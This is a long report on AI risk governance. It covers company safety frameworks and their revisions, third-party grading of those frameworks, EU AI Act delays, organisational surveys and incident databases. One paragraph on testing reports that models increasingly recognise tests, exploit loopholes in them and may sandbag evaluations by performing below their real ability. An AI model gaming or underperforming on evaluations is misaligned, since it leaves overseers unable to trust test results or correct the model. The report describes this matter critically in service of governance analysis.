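The halt at Critical lasts until OpenAI specifies safeguards for that level. OpenAI had specified none when it published this version in April 2025, so the halt was a placeholder for safeguards it expected to devise later. By August 2026, its tests of the Astra model suggested that it might already need them.

The selection criteria probably also exclude a chatbot that gradually deepens some users' delusions, even if the harm is serious and widespread. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the tracked capabilities. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would address persuasion risks through its terms of service, restrictions on political uses, and monitoring of how people used its models after release.

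### How far the documents trail the models

Publication dates give a rough measure of the lag.

| Document | Published | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | 8 weeks after ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 | September 2023 | 6 months after GPT-4 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | 9 months after GPT-4 |
| NIST generative AI profile | July 2024 | 20 months after ChatGPT |
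| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | 1 day before o3 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | May 2025 | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 |

The eight weeks in the first row are misleading because Congress ordered the NIST framework in a law that took effect in January 2021, and most of the drafting was over before ChatGPT came out. The profile's 20 months are a better measure of how long NIST took to respond to generative AI. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic released its first three generations of Claude.

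Companies revise their own policies much faster. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy up to May 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached a ninth, version 3.4, in July. Five of the nine took effect within a five-month period, so judging by dates alone, these policies hardly lag.

A company that can revise its policy in a week can also fit the policy to a model it is about to release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said that the standard mainly addresses chemical and biological weapons, and that criminals were more likely to get help with these by tricking the public model than by having an employee steal it. That may well be right,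 but outsiders had about a week to consider the change before Anthropic first applied the standard.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a draft policy from xAI, the developer of Grok, contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capability. The final policy, published in August, did not include the thresholds.

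### Grading the companies

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%. The median was 18%, and Cohere's policy scored lowest, at 8%.

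These figures partly reflect the choice of benchmark. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best-performing competitor on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, using only practices that at least one AI company has already promised.

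| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from matching the best competitor on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis (setting limits and measuring against them) | 17% | 39% |

The novelty of AI does not easily explain the shortfall in governance. Companies in other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors, yet eight of the twelve AI companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer and seven scored zero for internal audit. A company could appoint an auditor this year. More time might help with analysis, where even the best commitments add up to only 39%, which suggests that the industry does not yet know how to set measurable limits on these risks.

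Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on describing how they decide whether to release a model, but none scored above 10% on looking for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. That weakness matters for learning from incidents because a policy that covers only a fixed list of dangers may give staff no procedure for handling one that isn't on the list.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent broad grading, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. No company got more than a C+ overall.

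| Company | Policy score, Stelling and colleagues | Policy grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D− overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of these four had published a safety framework.

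Although the two reviews rank the companies similarly, they are not independent. The institute's panel chose the grades itself but used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The reviews also express similar judgements as very different scores. SaferAI gave Anthropic's policy 34%, which looks much worse than the institute's B−, though part of the difference may be because Anthropic rewrote the policy between the two reviews.

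Small grade changes between editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in 2025 to a C in 2026, but it scored 2.28 in 2026 and needed only 2.3 for a C+. The institute had also added two indicators and a panel member between the editions. Some indicators reward agreement with the institute's outlook. One gives companies credit for answering its survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Critics of that call could reasonably discount the overall grades, but the specific gaps the panel found do not depend on it.

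Several of those gaps concern who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group. The panel could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt deployment independently of executives. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

A more basic limitation of both reviews is that they grade documents. A company with good private practices scores badly if its policy is short, and one that publishes detailed promises scores well even if it ignores them. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The criteria of Stelling and colleagues also reward having a threshold, even one too high to catch anything. The low scores are good evidence that companies have promised little that outsiders can verify, but weaker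 evidence about how dangerous the companies' models are.

### What developers report about their models

Published test results also suggest that developers pay more attention to capability than to safety. Stanford HAI checked which results developers had reported for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It covered nine benchmarks of capability, such as mathematics and programming, and nine of safety and responsibility, such as bias, resistance to misuse and manipulation. Developers had reported 36 of 63 results on capability but only 5 of 63 on safety and responsibility. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the safety benchmarks.

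Developers test their models for safety internally but rarely publish the results on a common set of benchmarks, so the empty cells don't mean that nobody ran the tests. As a result, customers can see which model is better at programming but usually can't see which is harder to misuse. This gives companies less commercial incentive to make their models safer.

Safety is hard to measure partly because the right test depends on how a system is used. A fairness test that suits a hiring tool may be useless for a clinic, whereas a mathematics problem has the same answer everywhere. Stanford HAI also cites studies in which training a model to improve on one dimension, such as privacy, made it worse on another, such as fairness. There is no agreed way to weigh such losses against the gains, so a single safety score would hide choices that people disagree about.

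Companies also became less open by one widely used measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on users. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall comes from changes to the index, because the 2025 edition revised the indicators and added several companies, including xAI, which scored very low. The 18-point drop therefore overstates how much any given company changed. An average of 40 is still low, and companies disclose especially little about what happens after deployment, the information most needed to learn from incidents.

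### Why testing falls behind

Even companies that want to test thoroughly before each release face practical problems, the simplest of which is lack of time. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months, but in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed its teams to prioritize frequency over quality. Anthropic also disclosed that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI cites more frequent releases in its framework as a reason for relying on automated evaluations. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

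The most informative tests are often the slowest. Anthropic (2026) describes this problem in assessing the risk of biological weapons. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, because knowing the answers is different from being able to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more about the risk. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The results can still help researchers understand the next model, but they come too late to inform the decision about the model tested.

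A second problem is that nobody knows what evaluation result would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's original policy called for a safety margin large enough that a model would have to grow sixfold before reaching a dangerous threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because evaluations could not reliably predict how much further growth was safe. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

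Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a good score may be very weak evidence. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model is "sandbagging", or performing below its real ability on a test, staff should find a way around it or assume the highest ability the model might plausibly have. This rule is sensible, but it works only if staff notice the sandbagging.

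Ordinary testing can mislead because real users include people trying to break the product. Stanford HAI reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under normal use. When testers used prompts designed to get around the safeguards, every model did worse.

Outside testers could catch some of what a developer misses or prefers not to see, but they have little independence. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that payment from developers compromised some of the outside testing. None of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues read promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute assessed. These trials compare people who have the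 model's help with people who don't, and are the most direct way to find out whether a model makes an attack easier.

Another weakness is the timing of external tests. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its external tests related to internal use, and it said that the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. For dangers that arise inside the developer, internal use is already deployment, so such tests come after it. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, since competitors may do the same without saying so.

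### Promises that depend on rivals

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when a model came close to a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

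OpenAI presented its April 2025 revision as an improvement. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for safeguards. But the revision also contained a clause about competitors. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it rated a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Earlier, it had said it would release nothing above "medium". (That older limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards, while the new ratings describe its abilities before them, so the two are not directly comparable.)

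According to The Decoder, the clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements only if overall risk does not increase, OpenAI announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger that one more release adds. If anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, withholding a second model protects few people, and its developer loses customers.

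Critics answer that small additions accumulate. If each of four developers in turn accepts a 10% increase over the existing danger because 10% seems negligible, the danger is 46% higher after four releases, although nobody approved an increase of that size. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time. OpenAI's condition is that its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. This limits how far its standards could fall, but it also lets the least careful developer determine the limit.

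Anthropic's change went further. The company had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would stop if it could not meet that standard. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February no longer contains that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever other companies do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry.

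The main reason Anthropic gives is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says that its thresholds proved ambiguous, that the US government had moved slowly, and that a single company may be unable to achieve some of the security Anthropic had envisaged. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

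Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, add that the old rule may have backfired. Reaching a high threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason to avoid concluding that it had reached one. They also point out that the pledge was never absolute. The first version allowed exceptions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought a real pause was unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

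They still have serious objections. They think that without its pledge to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have caused a scandal, but Anthropic probably won't cause one by acknowledging high risk in a report and defending the release. They also argue that a company that thinks only collective action can solve the problem should campaign harder for regulation. The Future of Life Institute's panel was harsher, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

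Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had contained the risks. Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold. Two weeks after saying so, it rewrote the policy and replaced the threshold with a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so there was still some scrutiny. But a fixed limit is most useful when a model approaches it, and Anthropic replaced this one at that point.

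In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months, it now publishes a risk report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress on them. The risk reports must undergo outside review only if they cover extremely capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Williams and Freund conclude that the company still largely evaluates itself. An April 2026 revision also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews.

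Anthropic's new policy still provides for delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will hold the model back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model meets that standard and Anthropic does not. In the race model of Han and colleagues, a promise to match careful rivals can work without enforcement only when the danger is near the upper end of the range in which teams cut corners. Even then, the companies must be able to see one another's safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

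These policies are weaker than they were, but they still have some effect. OpenAI kept its rule to halt at Critical in the 2025 revision, and tests pointing to that level were one of the two reported reasons for its pause in August 2026. When OpenAI revised its policy in 2025 and Anthropic revised its own in February 2026, both cited competition and their experience with testing, and neither gave an incident as the reason. Both revisions gave the companies more freedom to continue instead of pausing.

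### Laws that wait for standards

Law could make such promises harder to withdraw, but some laws depend on what companies write in their own frameworks. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that many commitments are so vague that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague.

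The European Union has made managing AI risks a legal duty, but the requirements have been slow to take effect. Its AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers and grading students. Companies that supply such systems must manage the risks throughout each system's life, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

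The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The first set of duties had been six days from taking effect. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards companies would follow to comply were not ready. The first duties will now apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released.

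The argument for postponement is that a company that must comply without standards has to guess what regulators will accept, and may spend heavily on the wrong measures. But employers, banks and schools will keep adopting AI in the meantime, and may later have to rebuild or replace any system they install before December 2027. The postponement does not affect the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. It mostly affects businesses that sell or use AI for decisions about people. Until the new dates, safeguards on those decisions will depend on older laws, such as data protection and discrimination laws, and on what each business chooses to do.

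## Surveys of organisations that use AI

Most generative AI runs in organisations such as banks, shops, hospitals and government offices, which buy or rent it. Outsiders learn how these organisations control it mainly from surveys in which the organisations describe their own practices.

### How widely organisations use AI

Estimates of AI use differ by a factor of more than four. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 89% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a figure of 17% to 20% for American businesses.

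Much of the difference comes from who answers the surveys. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, while the Census Bureau's survey represents American businesses of every size, most of them small. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Individuals report more use than firms do. In one survey cited in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 41% of respondents said they used generative AI for work, some presumably without their employer's knowledge.

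The trend is also hard to read because the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025, from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that figures from before and after the change are therefore not comparable. Growth was already fast under the old question, at 68% in the year to September 2025 by Allen's calculation.

In McKinsey's sample, the share of organisations using AI rose from 78% in 2024 to 88% in 2025 and then almost stopped growing, but the organisations are using it more intensively. The share of large companies that had scaled up AI agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller companies that had done so stayed at 22%.

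### Maturity scores

Stanford HAI and McKinsey have twice surveyed organisations about "responsible AI", meaning practices meant to keep AI safe, fair and reliable. McKinsey converts the answers into a maturity score with four levels. At level 1, an organisation has developed basic practices. At level 2, it is integrating them into its work. At level 3, it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4, it runs a comprehensive programme that anticipates problems.

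The average score rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025, and the share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. The typical organisation therefore has some rules but is still working out how to apply them. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), only about a third of organisations had reached level 3 in strategy, governance or control of agents.

The two waves of McKinsey's survey are not strictly comparable. The first, described in *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and used four dimensions. The second covered about 500 organisations, none of them in China, and added control of agents as a fifth dimension. Scores on that dimension were low, so adding it probably made the improvement look smaller. Regional scores need more caution, because McKinsey gave American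 firms 2.4 in the first wave while Stanford HAI gives North America 2.1 for the same year, a difference as large as the global improvement.

Organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI, such as a dedicated governance team, had an average score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without one. The score partly measures governance itself, which weakens the evidence for appointing an owner.

Respondents most often named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle to responsible AI (59%, up from 51%), followed by budgets (48%) and regulatory uncertainty (41%). Only 14% named a lack of support from executives. This suggests that many organisations want better controls but do not know how to build them.

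When McKinsey asked what was keeping organisations from using agents at full scale, 62% named security and risk concerns, far more than named any other obstacle. Only 8% of organisations had reported an AI incident, so most of those concerned about risk had become cautious without an incident of their own. But slightly more respondents said their responsible AI policies had sped up their products' route to market (19%) than said the policies had slowed it (16%).

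### Incidents at about forty organisations

In both waves of the survey, 8% of organisations reported an incident under the OECD's definition, which excludes near misses. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, which Stanford HAI describes as an increase in the number of incidents.

That rise is based on very few organisations. Eight per cent of 500 organisations is 40, and the published percentages fit a group of 38, of which 19 had three to five incidents. In the first wave, 30% of about 60 organisations is 18, so roughly the same number gave this answer both times. The share with one or two incidents fell from 42% to 29%, and the share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%. If each organisation had the middle number in its range, and "ten or more" counts as ten, the average was about four incidents in both waves. The survey therefore provides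 little evidence that affected organisations were having more incidents.

The decline in confidence is more convincing. The share of affected organisations that rated their response to incidents "good" or "excellent" fell from 67% to 42%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce even in groups this small. The organisations may have handled incidents worse or learned how much a good response requires. McKinsey stresses that almost 60% had "satisfactory or negative" views of their response, but more than half of those chose "satisfactory".

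McKinsey compared the averages of two different groups and did not report what the same organisations did before and after an incident, so its results can't show whether an incident led an organisation to test more or deploy less.

### Risks in the model and risks in its use

When an organisation has an incident, the fault may lie in the model it bought or in how it used the model. Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom (2026), of MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, separate these two kinds of fault in *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, drawing on 62 interviews with data and technology executives from 41 organisations.

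Embedded risks come with the technology, including biased training data, false statements presented as fact and changes in behaviour when the vendor updates the model. Enacted risks come from the organisation's own choices, such as what data staff may enter, whether anyone must check the output and what an agent is allowed to do.

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to draft a job advertisement and it invents a qualification that the job does not need. The invented qualification is an embedded risk, and if the company publishes the advertisement because nobody had to check it, that is an enacted risk. Connecting the chatbot to the company's files creates more enacted risks. For example, a manager who asks about typical salaries might see the executives' pay, because the company never restricted access to those files and had relied on nobody finding them.

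Agents add a problem that van der Meulen and colleagues call "autonomy creep", in which an organisation delegates one small task after another without reconsidering who supervises the whole. For example, an agent might get permission to read salary data for one task and to post on job sites for another, without anyone considering whether it should have both.

An organisation can reduce enacted risks itself, but it can only manage embedded ones, for example by testing models independently or requiring vendors to give notice of changes. Its controls can also become outdated without any decision on its part, because a chatbot it tested carefully may be noticeably different a few months later. One executive said that a model provider did not let employees show customers a slide deck more than 48 hours old, because its information would be out of date.

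The distinction also limits what developers learn from their customers' incidents. A company that publishes a false advertisement may start checking every draft. This makes the company safer, but the developer has no reason to test its next model differently unless someone reports the fault.

The executives all belonged to one of the center's advisory boards, and member organisations fund its research. Interviews with such a group are a good way to discover kinds of risk, but they can't show how common each kind is.

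### Who could stop a system

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy, asked more than 3,400 of them how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of those polled, 32% said within an hour, 7% said it would take longer, and 56% did not know.

ISACA also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Of the respondents, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer. Another 20% did not know. Responsibility for harm is different from authority to stop a system, and a board that is accountable for a chatbot is unlikely to be available to turn it off at short notice.

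In a release on its 681 European respondents, ISACA (2026) reported that 21% could halt a system within half an hour and 59% did not know how long it would take. It suggested that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for longer than half an hour. The answers don't support this conclusion, because respondents who don't know may work in organisations that can shut a system down quickly. An auditor, for example, may be unaware of a procedure that the operations team practises regularly. The answers do show that many people whose work involves security or audit could not say how a shutdown would go, which is a weakness in itself.

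Survey headlines can exaggerate much more. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) describes a poll in which Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance products, asked 230 American bankers where their bank was least prepared. Of these, 34% chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, which add up to the headline's 72%. But a bank can be least prepared on kill switches and still have a working one.

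### Whether the gap is widening

ISACA's polls show almost no change in the gap between AI use and AI policy from 2025 to 2026. In ISACA's *Digital trust pros say increased AI skills and knowledge needed* (2025), 81% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation used AI, and 28% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, a difference of 53 percentage points. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), the figures were 90% and 38%, a difference of 52 points. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, nevertheless said in the European release that the gap between deployment and governance "is not closing; it is growing".

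Stanford HAI's data allow a closer test, because respondents said which risks were relevant to their organisation and which ones it was actively reducing.

| Risk | Relevant, 2025 | Actively reduced, 2025 | Difference, 2024 | Difference, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 5 points | 3 points |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 13 points | 11 points |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 13 points | 10 points |
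| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 14 points | 10 points |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 19 points | 11 points |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | Not in the survey | 15 points |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 5 points | 8 points |

The gap between concern and action narrowed for the five risks that respondents most often considered relevant. For privacy, though, slightly fewer organisations were taking action than a year earlier, and the gap narrowed only because concern fell faster. Action on fairness also fell, and faster than concern did.

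The case for a widening gap is stronger for agents. Large companies are adopting them quickly, and of the risks in the table, autonomous or unintended actions show the biggest difference between concern and action. But McKinsey added this risk only in the second wave, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Counting the organisations that use AI also misses changes in what they let it do. A company that used a chatbot to draft emails in 2025 and an agent to make payments in 2026 counts as one user in both years, even if the possible damage is far greater and its policy has not changed.

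So the common claim is wrong about written policies, at least in these surveys, and may be right about the most autonomous systems.

### What self-reports hide

An organisation can report only the incidents it notices. If a recruitment tool unfairly rejects applicants who never learn why, the employer may honestly report no incidents. Better monitoring would raise the number it reports, so a low reported rate can be a sign of weak oversight. In McKinsey's survey, between 3% and 5% of respondents said they did not know whether their organisation had had an incident.

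The wording of a question also affects the results. In a survey by Optro, a vendor of governance software, reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Enterprises Are Scaling AI Faster Than They Can Govern It*, 40% of organisations had experienced inaccurate AI outputs in the past year. Optro has an interest in a high number, but the contrast with McKinsey's 8% suggests that many people don't think of a wrong answer as an "incident", even if someone acts on it.

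Respondents also have reasons to flatter their organisations. McKinsey surveyed people with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment, so many were assessing their own work. Among them, 11% reported having no policy, compared with 25% in ISACA's broader poll a few weeks later. The samples differ in other ways, and people who write policies are also more likely to know that they exist. A quarter of McKinsey's respondents said that responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, although only 8% in either wave reported having any incidents. Some may have been thinking of older or smaller incidents, and others may have credited their policies with preventing harms that would not have happened anyway.

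Finally, an organisation may have an AI policy without putting it into practice. In ISACA's poll, 38% of organisations had a comprehensive policy, but only 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI (*The AI security gap*, 2026). Similarly, 18% of respondents said their organisation had a rule on disclosing the use of AI in work products and enforced it, while 20% said it had one but did not enforce it consistently.

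## Incident databases

Surveys capture only the incidents that organisations notice and admit. Public databases draw mainly on news reports, so they can also include incidents an organisation would rather not disclose. They hold thousands of entries, but interpreting their rising totals requires knowing how incidents are added and how much people are using AI.

### How entries get in

The AI Incident Database's coverage depends heavily on what a small group of people reads. Anyone can submit a report, and most contributors do so when they happen to read an article about an incident. Human editors accept reports of alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system and group reports of the same event into one entry. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, report that 123 named contributors had made 84% of the database's 5,866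 submissions by mid-2026.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers clusters of articles in several languages from a news service and uses language models to sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries, so a lawsuit filed a year after a death can look like a new incident.

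Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looks like almost a tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

A single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover many cases. The database had only 12 matching entries for 2025, but two of them described whole groups of users or chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 entries represented about 10,000 to 110,000 instances of harm.

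### Why a count is not a rate

Stanford HAI uses the AI Incident Database for its yearly count of AI incidents because it considers those records more reliable and stable. The count stayed below 100 until 2022.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Recent counts | 233 incidents in 2024, 362 in 2025 | 435 incidents in January 2026, a monthly peak |
| Total by mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

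Editors keep adding older incidents, so the yearly figures change. The OECD's peak month was also well above its six-month average of 326.

An increase in the count can have three causes, because

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded.

Incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If AI use doubled over the same period and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, there were about 22% fewer incidents per use (1.55 ÷ 2 = 0.78). The result depends on how use is measured.

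| Measure of use | Growth | Recorded incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI, year to September 2025 | 68% | About 8% fewer |
| A hypothetical doubling | 100% | About 22% fewer |
| Average weekly users of ChatGPT, 2024 to 2025 | About 160% | About 40% fewer |

The first row uses the growth rate that Allen calculated from the Census Bureau's survey. The last row is a rough estimate based on user numbers that Mengesha and colleagues collected (140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025), and it assumes steady growth within each year. Neither measure quite fits the database, which also covers systems such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. User counts also don't distinguish someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe from someone whose agent makes payments.

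The share of incidents that gets recorded is even harder to measure. If use doubled and journalists began reporting a 30% larger share of incidents, incidents per use would have fallen by about 40%. If use doubled but journalists lost interest and reported half the share they used to, incidents per use would have risen by 55%.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where Americans sought support for either. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results showing how often different models responded badly. Mengesha and colleagues extended these figures to other companies' chatbots and obtained the following estimates.

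| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by about 44% |

By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of harmful responses rose. The per-conversation rate is useful for comparing models, and the total for planning crisis services.

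The absolute numbers are probably too high, because OpenAI's test results came from deliberately challenging conversations. The trend is also uncertain. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for plausible errors, they estimated only a 59% probability that exposure had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation had risen. In the remaining cases, they could not classify the trend.

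### What never reaches a database

Six things must happen before an incident enters a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and keep a record. The record has to reach someone willing to report it, a contributor or the OECD's software has to find the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each step had a 70% chance of success, only about 12% of incidents would enter the database.

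Some incidents are much more likely than others to be recorded in a database. Mengesha and colleagues say that an American chatbot's shocking answer is very likely to get an entry if it spreads on social media. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

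Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. The OECD's multilingual software reduces the language bias, but it still detects only events that journalists have written about. Journalists favour what is new, so a fault that comes to seem routine may disappear from the count while it continues to harm people.

Both databases also miss most incidents that companies catch themselves. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) reports that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts had revealed the rest. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people had reported 38% of incidents and automated monitors had caught the others. Production incidents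 at cloud providers are a different mix from public scandals, but the contrast suggests that incidents caught by monitoring rarely become public. The 5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often companies detect their own incidents.

### Which weakness an incident exposes

Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether oversight had failed. Several systems classify incidents, mostly by technical cause or type of harm, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole AI Incident Database. Sorting incidents by the control that failed is more useful for judging whether they reveal weak oversight.

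| Weakness exposed | Typical incident | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests missed a behaviour | A chatbot that passed its tests encourages a user's delusions | The tests and their results |
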